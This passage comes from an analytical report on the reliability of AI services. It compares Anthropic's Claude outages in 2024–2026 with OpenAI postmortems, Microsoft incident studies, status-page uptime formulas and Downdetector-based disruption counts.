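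That delay hid the damage during most of the rollout, which ran from 14:51 to 15:20 Pacific time. Alerts fired at 15:13, and users began to notice problems at 15:16, when stopping the rollout would have protected few clusters. As the caches emptied, machines also had to look up addresses again, which added to the load on the control plane.

Engineers identified the cause at 15:16 but couldn't undo the change, because removing the monitoring service required access to the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. In parallel, they tried making the clusters smaller, blocking network access to the control plane's administrative functions, and adding servers to it. The first cluster recovered at 16:36, 80 minutes after they found the cause, and the last one at 19:38. Some clusters recovered late because many services tried to download files at the same time and exceeded the limits again.

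Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) argues that ordinary tests are poorly suited to this kind of fault because all the software can work correctly and still overload something else. A gradual rollout can even make the fault harder to trace. It keeps the early damage small, so engineers may not notice the fault until after the rollout, when it is harder to connect the change with its effects. Surfing Complexity also points out that any of the three emergency measures could have made the outage worse.

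OpenAI had a similar failure 16 days earlier, on November 25. It changed some Kubernetes labels without trouble on small clusters, but the change overwhelmed the control plane in three of its largest GPU clusters, according to OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024). Error rates reached 13% for ChatGPT's paid plans and 23% for its Enterprise plan. OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on when the problems ended. API errors were over by 13:00 according to its later explanation, but a few customers still had trouble until 15:45 according to its status log.

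The dependence on DNS had also caused problems. On December 4, an upgrade cut OpenAI's identity system off from its DNS cache. Requests stalled for 30 seconds, and 45% of API requests ended in errors that looked like cancellations by the customer, according to OpenAI's *API & ChatGPT Performance Degradation* (2024). It would have been much harder to foresee that the two weaknesses would combine a week later than to fix either one. But even though the company had frozen some kinds of infrastructure deployment after November 25, it deployed the monitoring service to every cluster within half an hour.

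After the December 11 outage, OpenAI promised more gradual rollouts that also monitor the control plane, tests with deliberately bad changes, and faster startup for whole clusters. It also planned to make running services less dependent on the control plane and to give engineers emergency access to it. Six months later, engineers again lacked emergency access, this time to GPU servers that had lost their network connection. OpenAI may well have kept its promise of emergency access, since that promise covered only the control plane.

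### Minutes or hours

On July 9, 2025, OpenAI deployed faulty code to a control plane that mostly managed low-priority work but also some servers that answered users. Engineers rolled the code back, the ordinary remedy that the fault in December had blocked. The failure was over in 55 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). It affected one model in the API for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35.

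Two weeks earlier, an incorrect routing rule had sent requests to the wrong service. Most requests to one part of the API failed for 13 minutes, until engineers removed the rule, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025). That explanation is only two sentences longer than Anthropic's for January 14, but it includes the change that caused the failure, the exact times and a rough share of failed requests. Anthropic could therefore have published much more detail without writing a long report.

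Bad changes caused several other OpenAI outages in 2026. The one described most like Anthropic's happened on February 12, when a "routine service deployment" deleted a setting that ChatGPT needed to route requests. Successful conversation requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, according to OpenAI (2026). Service returned as the deployment finished, because the new copies of the service had the correct setting. This shows that undoing a deployment isn't always the fastest repair, although engineers did pause this one to protect clusters it hadn't reached.

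OpenAI's March 4 outage is closer to the January 14 outage in its effect on capacity. A circuit breaker, a safety mechanism that stops risky operations, had paused some changes to how OpenAI divided its machines among models. Automated software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took many inference engines out of service, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI had promised a circuit breaker after the July 2025 failure, but it hasn't said whether this was the same one.

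Three more failures began with changes to settings. On February 3, a change that had passed its tests broke logins and conversations in ChatGPT, and retries slowed recovery in one region (OpenAI, 2026). On June 2, a change used up capacity that several services shared, and customers of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, wrongly received 429 rate-limit errors (OpenAI, 2026). On July 14, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to too few servers (OpenAI, 2026). Uneven traffic had similarly overloaded some of Claude's servers on January 12–13.

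| OpenAI outage | What ended it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| June 24, 2025 | Removing the routing rule | 13 min |
| February 12, 2026 | Finishing the deployment | 20 min |
| March 4, 2026 | Reassigning machines by hand | 30 min |
| July 14, 2026 | Undoing the routing change | 40 min |
| July 9, 2025 | Rolling back the code | 55 min |
| June 2, 2026 | Turning off the new settings and redirecting traffic | 2 h 15 min |
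| February 3, 2026 | Turning off the new feature | 2 h 53 min (51 min in most regions) |
| December 11, 2024 | Regaining access, then removing the service | 4 h 22 min |
| June 10, 2025 | Rebuilding and restarting servers | 15 h 24 min |

Anthropic's "approximately 4 hours" is far longer than any of the simple reversals. In both of the longest outages, engineers had lost their normal way of repairing the machines. Something similar could have happened at Anthropic, or its engineers could have spent the time on the wrong fix. Slow model loading alone is a less convincing explanation because OpenAI brought its inference engines back within half an hour on March 4. That comparison is rough because it's unclear how many engines OpenAI lost or whether they all had to reload their models.

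In another OpenAI outage, on July 25, 2026, engineers restored service by rolling back a bad configuration, but a bug had prevented them from properly blocking it. Automated software deployed it again, and errors returned 94 minutes after the first recovery (OpenAI, 2026). A repeat deployment would fit Anthropic's return to "identified" on January 14 as well as a partial fix does, but there is no evidence for it.

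Lost capacity can also go unnoticed until demand rises. On February 10, 2026, one group of servers for ChatGPT's paid plans still hadn't recovered all its capacity after an earlier reassignment. According to OpenAI (2026), requests began to fail at 08:03 Pacific time, when morning traffic exceeded the remaining capacity. Engineers rejected some requests, turned off certain retries and added servers, but some of the capacity they moved was incompatible and caused a few more errors. The outage lasted 105 minutes. The delay between the reassignment and the first failures makes it more plausible that the deployment behind the January 14 outage happened well before the first errors.

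### Microsoft's 156 incidents

Companies choose which outages to explain, so OpenAI's accounts can't show how common bad changes are. Ranganathan and colleagues used Microsoft's internal records to examine 156 incidents from April to June 2025. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most serious, to 4. The study covered incidents rated 2 and 2.5. Those rated 2.5 do as much damage as those rated 2, but staff resolve them during business hours.

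Five engineers each sorted about 31 incidents into one of four categories. To test the method, the researchers had 31 incidents labeled again and found about 90% agreement. They also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study's kappa was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the 31 incidents had the same mix of categories as the full set, chance agreement would be about 43%, and two disagreements would give a kappa of 0.89. The labels are therefore consistent, but two engineers can follow the same rule and both miss the real cause.

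| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment templates, broken machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing headers (data attached to a request) |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Rollouts, poor alerts, uneven traffic |

The January 14 outage could belong in three of these categories. Ranganathan and colleagues put shortages of computing capacity and faulty deployment templates under infrastructure, exhausted resources under the inference engine, and rollout problems under operations. They classified an incident with several causes by the one its summary mentioned first. Anthropic mentioned the deployment before the lost capacity, so the outage would probably fall under operations, or under infrastructure if a template was at fault.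 If the summary had begun with overloaded servers, the outage would have fallen under the inference engine.

This makes it hard to count bad deployments. Templates account for about 8 of the 156 incidents and rollout windows for 2, which together make 6%. Another 20 or so involved wrong or missing headers, which the researchers associate with rollouts. Including these raises the share to about 19%. Even that could be too low, because some engine failures may have begun with a deployment that the summary didn't mention first.

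Monitoring detected 115 of the incidents, or 74%, before customers reported them. Engineers most often only watched, which was enough in 48% of cases. They changed code or settings in 28%, added capacity in 10%, restarted machines in 9% and redirected traffic in 4%. The study has no separate category for rollbacks, which may be counted as changes to code or settings.

A quarter of Microsoft's incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April, and more than 49 hours in May. The Claude outage was shorter, at four hours, but nearly all of Microsoft's incidents affected a single endpoint, and many may have been much less urgent than an outage of two popular models.

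That difference limits the comparison. Microsoft would probably have rated an outage as broad as Anthropic's more serious than 2, and the study doesn't include incidents rated that serious. It also covers only three months at one company, whose serving system changed during that time.

### Why another Microsoft study blames infrastructure

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also used Microsoft's records but ranked the causes differently. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of serious incidents, configuration 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, customers' incorrect use of the services 14.1%, and operating errors by staff 12.7%.

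The studies' different scopes are part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues studied incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 across Microsoft's generative AI services, including the tools customers use to train their own versions of a model. In 35.7% of the serious incidents, the main symptom was that something, such as a customer's model, failed to deploy, which is different from a deployment breaking a working service. In another 14.5%, the service responded, but the answer was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Ranganathan and colleagues looked only at the serving of models, where timeouts and overloads make up more of the total.

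The difference in categories matters at least as much. Chen and colleagues have no category for the inference engine, so they had to classify an incident in which requests timed out by its underlying cause, perhaps a worn-out GPU or a limit that was too low. Ranganathan and colleagues count timeouts and exhausted resources as causes, and these two make up about 42% of their incidents. Many of the 60% of incidents they assign to the inference engine are therefore classified by how the service failed, and the underlying cause could still have been hardware, settings or a bad change.

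The two studies also define infrastructure differently. Chen and colleagues would probably classify a faulty deployment template as a configuration problem. Moving the 8 template incidents to configuration would lower the infrastructure share in the 2025 data from 20% to 15% and raise the configuration share from 16% to 21%, close to the 24.5% in the older data.

In that older data, infrastructure leads configuration by only 2.7 percentage points. Microsoft doesn't allow the researchers to publish how many serious incidents they examined. They would have needed about 2,800 for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error, which is a lot to read and label by hand. The order of the top two causes may therefore be due to chance.

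Chen and colleagues give an example, very similar to the January 14 outage, in which engineers doing maintenance set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed. They classify this as a configuration problem, although users would have experienced it as a shortage of capacity.

Their repair figures give another estimate of how often changes contribute to incidents. Engineers ended 15.2% of the serious incidents with a rollback (8.9% by reverting software and 6.3% by reverting settings). A rollback only helps if a change caused or worsened the problem, so changes probably contributed to at least that share. The true share is likely higher, because engineers can also correct a bad change instead of reverting it, as they did with settings in many of the other incidents.

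In this study, people rather than automated alerts reported 38.3% of incidents with generative AI services, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Of the automated alerts for the AI services, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for the other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain some of the difference. In 2025, Ranganathan and colleagues found that people reported about 26% of serious incidents. That lower share doesn't prove that monitoring had improved, because the figures in this study cover incidents of every severity.

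Both studies suggest that bad changes cause a substantial minority of serious incidents at Microsoft, and they seem to be more prominent in outages that affect many users at once. Between November 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI blamed at least 12 outages on changes to its own systems. That may partly reflect which outages it chose to explain, but there is also reason to expect changes to cause many large outages, because a deployment can reach thousands of machines within minutes, while a broken machine usually removes only its own capacity.

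## Claude's reliability after January 2026

After the January 14 outage, Anthropic promised safeguards against similar disruptions from deployments. It isn't known to have blamed a deployment for any Claude outage since then, but it has explained so few outages that this is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Claude's overall reliability improved between spring and early autumn.

### What the availability figures count

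Anthropic's status page shows each product's availability over the last 90 days. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites availability of about 99.05% for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April. The institute, which studies digital infrastructure, converts this to roughly 20 hours of disruption and calls that level of availability substandard for business software. The period began in late January, so it doesn't include the January 14 outage.

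On June 10, Anthropic (2026) reported uptime of 99.17% for the API and 98.82% for the chat website. Both had improved by August 26 (Anthropic, 2026). The September figures come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

| 90 days ending | Claude.ai | Claude API | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10 | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% |
| August 26 | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% |
| September 4 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.44% |

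The June and August periods overlap by only about two weeks, so the improvement between them is real by this measure. The small rise in September means much less, because a failure of several models on June 5 had by then dropped out of the 90-day period. That failure lasted more than three hours, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026).

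These percentages don't measure the share of requests that succeeded. Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* explains that staff set each product to a state such as "partial outage" or "major outage", and the software then calculates:

downtime = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes

"Degraded performance" counts as no downtime, and a company can edit the figures afterward. Anthropic's entry for January 14 was open for 343 minutes. All of them would have counted as downtime if staff had marked the API as having a major outage throughout, compared with 103 minutes for a partial outage and none for degraded performance.

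A partial outage counts as 30% downtime, however many requests fail. If 10% of requests fail for an hour, as on June 16, and staff call it a partial outage, it counts as 18 minutes of downtime, although the failed requests amount to only six minutes' worth. But 18 minutes is far too low for a customer who uses only one model if that model fails completely for the hour.

Uptime Institute's figure of 20 hours is therefore weighted. If every failure in that period was a partial outage, the API had problems for about 68 hours. Notebookcheck's figure of 13 hours "without service", converted from claude.ai's 99.4% uptime, is flawed for the same reason.

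Notebookcheck also gives uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.94% for OpenAI's API. By these figures, Claude's API had about eight times as much downtime as OpenAI's. But each company decides what to record as an outage, so the true ratio could be quite different.

### Ookla's 51 days

Claude looks much less reliable than its competitors in Ookla's study of US Downdetector reports from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026. Ookla found 51 "high-signal disruption days" across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude had 39 of them, Gemini seven, Microsoft Copilot three and ChatGPT two, according to IEEE ComSoc.

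A day counts if a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports. NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* specifies that Ookla took the median over all 471 days, which is a poor baseline for a service that grew enormously during that time.

Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. That period covers about 195 of the 471 days. Claude's median day had the 236th lowest count overall, so it was roughly the 41st lowest of the 276 days after mid-July. Ookla therefore compared Claude's busy days in 2026 with one of its quieter days after it became popular.

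In an extreme case, this method could find disruption where there was none. Suppose a service gets 50 reports a day for 240 days, then its user base grows to 12 times its size and it gets 600 a day for the next 231 days. The median is 50 reports a day, so all 231 later days count as disrupted, even though each user is no more likely to have a problem than before.

The published totals also show that a day needed fewer reports to count against Claude than against ChatGPT. Claude received 314,996 reports in the whole quarter, which included 39 flagged days, so its threshold was below about 8,100 reports a day. ChatGPT's monthly median fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later. If its median for the whole period was between those two, its threshold was between about 11,700 and 21,600.

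A more recent baseline would flag far fewer days. IEEE ComSoc gives Claude's "average" for March as 2,830 reports a day, but NoCode.tech's total of 192,773 reports for the month works out to about 6,200 a day, so 2,830 is probably the median. Given that total, at most six days in March can have exceeded 28,300 reports, which is ten times the IEEE ComSoc figure.

Still, growth probably doesn't explain everything. User reports of problems with Claude nearly tripled from February to March. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate by the web traffic firm Similarweb that Claude's user growth more than doubled in March. Even if the number of users had doubled, reports grew faster. Claude's 99.05% availability for much of the same period also suggests real trouble, and that figure doesn't depend on how many people complain.

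It's unclear whether January 14 was one of the 39 days. If the 1,500 reports were the US total for that day, January 14 would count only if Claude's median was below 150.

### Fewer and shorter failures by autumn

Anthropic opened far fewer status entries in September than in July. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) gives these monthly counts:

| Month in 2026 | Incidents | Hours with an open incident |
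|---|---|---|
| April | 36 | 40 |
| May | 36 | 52 |
| June | 43 | 365 |
| July | 44 | 63 |
| August | 22 | 30 |
| September | 9 | 11 |
| October 1–24 | 6 | 6 |

The last column doesn't measure downtime. June had several real outages, including one on June 22 that affected five models for 90 minutes, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Claude Recovers After 90-Minute Multi-Model Outage* (2026), and one the next day that gave some users blank responses, according to the OECD. But these total far less than 365 hours, and a minor incident that staff left open for days is a more likely explanation. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) includes an October entry, about errors on a page that shows customers their usage, that stayed open for more than six days even though requests to Claude were unaffected. It lists a total of about 277 hours of "downtime" for all of Anthropic since March,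 less than the 365 hours the other list gives for June alone.

Failures of the models themselves also became shorter. Anthropic's log has at least ten entries about errors in Claude models from August 5 to 31, with a median length of 93 minutes, and nine from September 1 to October 24, with a median of 33 minutes. The samples are small, and an entry can stay open after the errors end, but the difference is large.

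The longest of these 19 entries, from August 5, was open for longer than the one for January 14. Anthropic announced at 07:05 UTC that it had found the cause of errors in three models, but it took six hours to deploy a fix, didn't close the entry until 14:14, and never published the cause.

### September 3 and September 29

On September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all failed within a few hours. Claude's main failure began at 13:26 UTC and ended at 16:16, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that Anthropic closed its entry seven minutes later. OpenAI logged an incident from 14:58 to 16:55. Google posted no outage notice for Gemini, though Downdetector collected around 500 reports about it.

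Many reports blamed a fault in a Microsoft data center region that the three companies supposedly shared. Notebookcheck found no such fault in Microsoft's published history, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a cause. Claude failed an hour and a half before ChatGPT, which makes a single shared fault less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a fault can spread.

Coincidence is more plausible than it may sound. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August. Claude.ai had an open incident during about 8% of hours in July and 4% in August. If the two companies' incidents were unrelated, about three of OpenAI's in July and one in August would have begun during a Claude.ai incident. Most such overlaps involve small faults that nobody connects, and it's much rarer for three companies to have serious faults at the same time.

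Whatever the cause, the failures showed a limit of using a second AI company as a backup. Switching models does little good when several services fail at once, as Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Customers also can't easily find out whether two providers depend on the same infrastructure.

The September 29 outage was shorter but affected more of Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) describes two successive problems. The first caused errors from 14:00 to 14:36 UTC. The second prevented many users from signing in, starting new chats, uploading files or buying anything until 14:59.

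Anthropic warned that some messages sent during that hour might not have been saved. This is worse than an ordinary failed request, because the user may have no reason to resend the message. Lost messages and failed sign-ins suggest a fault in a database or another shared system rather than in the servers that run the models. The database failure of March 11 also blocked sign-ins. Anthropic hasn't confirmed a cause for the September outage.

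Its updates were much more useful than those of January 14, when it posted the same sentence four times. This time it listed which functions had recovered, gave exact times for the errors, and advised signed-in users not to sign out.

### November and December

The quiet autumn ended in mid-November. Anthropic opened at least six entries from November 10 to 16, as many as Pingoru counted for Claude.ai in the first 24 days of October. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists errors in the new Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, two broader failures on November 13 and a fault in purchases. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026) shows that one of the November 13 failures affected all three products that had failed on January 14.

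On November 23, errors affected all of Anthropic's current models and some older ones. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of problems. A week of frequent incidents and one broad failure don't establish a new trend, especially without a full count for the month.

For 74 minutes on December 2, a payment problem prevented some customers who had bought credits from using Claude, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 2 December 2026* (2026). Similar delays had occurred on September 1 and October 1, when the API wrongly rejected requests because customers' balances appeared too low. An error rate that counts only server faults could miss these refusals because they look like the customer's mistake.

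### Too little capacity or too much haste

The two main explanations for Claude's unreliability in 2026 are that demand outgrew Anthropic's computing capacity and that Anthropic changed running systems too hastily.

Anthropic has openly attributed Claude's reliability problems to rising demand. In March, its engineer Palcuie blamed unprecedented growth for the general trend. In April, the company told Nolan that its infrastructure had been "stretched to meet" demand, "particularly at peak hours". Its annualized revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to $30 billion. It had begun limiting use at peak hours, and it tested removing Claude Code from the $20-a-month plan for about 2% of new subscribers.

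Anthropic's admission of a shortage is more credible because a company has some reason to hide one. But a shortage is also the more flattering explanation, since it attributes the outages to success. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power. This is a competitor's opinion and adds little to what Anthropic admitted.

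The times of the failures are a rough test of whether demand was the main problem, because if it was, failures should cluster in the busiest hours. Of the 19 entries about model errors from August 5 to October 24, eight began between 12:00 and 15:00 UTC, compared with the two or three expected from an even spread over the day. Those hours are morning in New York and afternoon in much of Europe, but before the working day in San Francisco, so the timing fits heavy demand better than changes made by engineers in California.

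This evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic's London team also works during those hours, automated software can deploy changes at any time, and a three-hour window chosen after looking at the data tends to look impressive. Eighteen of the 19 entries began on a weekday by UTC, but that pattern fits both explanations, because companies use Claude more and deploy more software during the working week.

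The evidence for haste is mostly a series of specific mistakes, including the January 14 deployment and the three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April. *Incident History* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's log for late April, also lists a version of Claude Code that crashed on startup. A shortage of servers does not directly explain any of these mistakes, though it may have led Anthropic to cut corners.

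Many customers suspected a shortage anyway. According to Nolan, some canceled their subscriptions, and some accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" them because it had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic replied that it had documented and fixed the specific technical causes of the problems, and it reset subscribers' usage limits. Kennedy welcomed the explanation but called the month-long wait for it "crummy".

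That dispute was mainly about bad answers, but customers also complained about outages. Harshith Vaddiparthy of the startup JustPaid, quoted by Runtime, argued that Claude's lead on benchmarks hardly matters if outages keep sending people back to ChatGPT. Some commenters in the Hacker News thread started by timpera blamed code written by AI, but gave no evidence. Palcuie replied in that thread, blaming rapid growth for the need to repair systems while they were running.

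A new model launch brings both problems at once, since it requires a large deployment and attracts users. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. About a week later, ten entries in the late-April log began and ended within a 60-hour period, and five of them concern errors in Opus 4.7. Ookla also found that Claude's bad days clustered around model releases and surges in demand, according to ICTbusiness.

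The improvement after July does not settle the dispute either. In April, Anthropic said its expanded deals with Amazon and Google would bring significant new capacity in the coming months, and the later fall in incidents fits that schedule. But extra capacity also helps a service withstand a bad deployment, so it could have reduced failures from both capacity shortages and bad deployments even if Anthropic's engineers were no more careful than before.

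### Counting later deployments

Anthropic is not known to have attributed any later outage to a deployment. Pingoru's two lists, Anthropic's own log and the reports on September 3 together contain at least 41 separate entries for August 5 to October 24, and none gives a deployment as the cause. The failures of January 21, March 11 and March 26–27 had other stated causes.

A broader definition would raise the count. The April entry about Claude Code clearly attributes the crash to a faulty release, since its title includes the version that crashed. But Claude Code runs on users' computers, and the fault didn't reduce serving capacity. The March 11 failure followed database maintenance, which is also a change to a running system.

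Zero is much less reassuring when Anthropic explains so little. It named a cause in only four of the 41 entries, and none of the four concerned errors in the models:

- **August 14**: an invalid security certificate on the status page itself.
- **August 28**: a fault at a cloud provider.
- **September 10**: a Windows update.
- **September 16**: a problem with Google Play.

Three of the four causes were faults at other companies. Anthropic may be more willing to name a cause when it isn't to blame. It also had practical reasons to name causes, since it used the Windows entry to tell users that reinstalling Claude's software wouldn't help.

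None of the 41 entries is known to have a postmortem, but at least three of January's had one. If bad changes were as common among the 37 unexplained entries as in the Microsoft study by Ranganathan and colleagues (6% to 19%), two to seven of them would have involved one. This estimate is very rough because many of the 37 were minor, but it shows that a count of zero is compatible with several bad deployments.

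The November 23 failure could plausibly have been a bad deployment followed by a quick rollback. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) gives 09:49 UTC as the time of the first post. Anthropic announced nine minutes later that it had found the cause, and ten minutes after that it had deployed a fix. If it was a rollback, Anthropic needed 19 minutes for a repair that took almost five hours on January 14. But a corrected routing rule or a restarted load balancer would look the same from outside.
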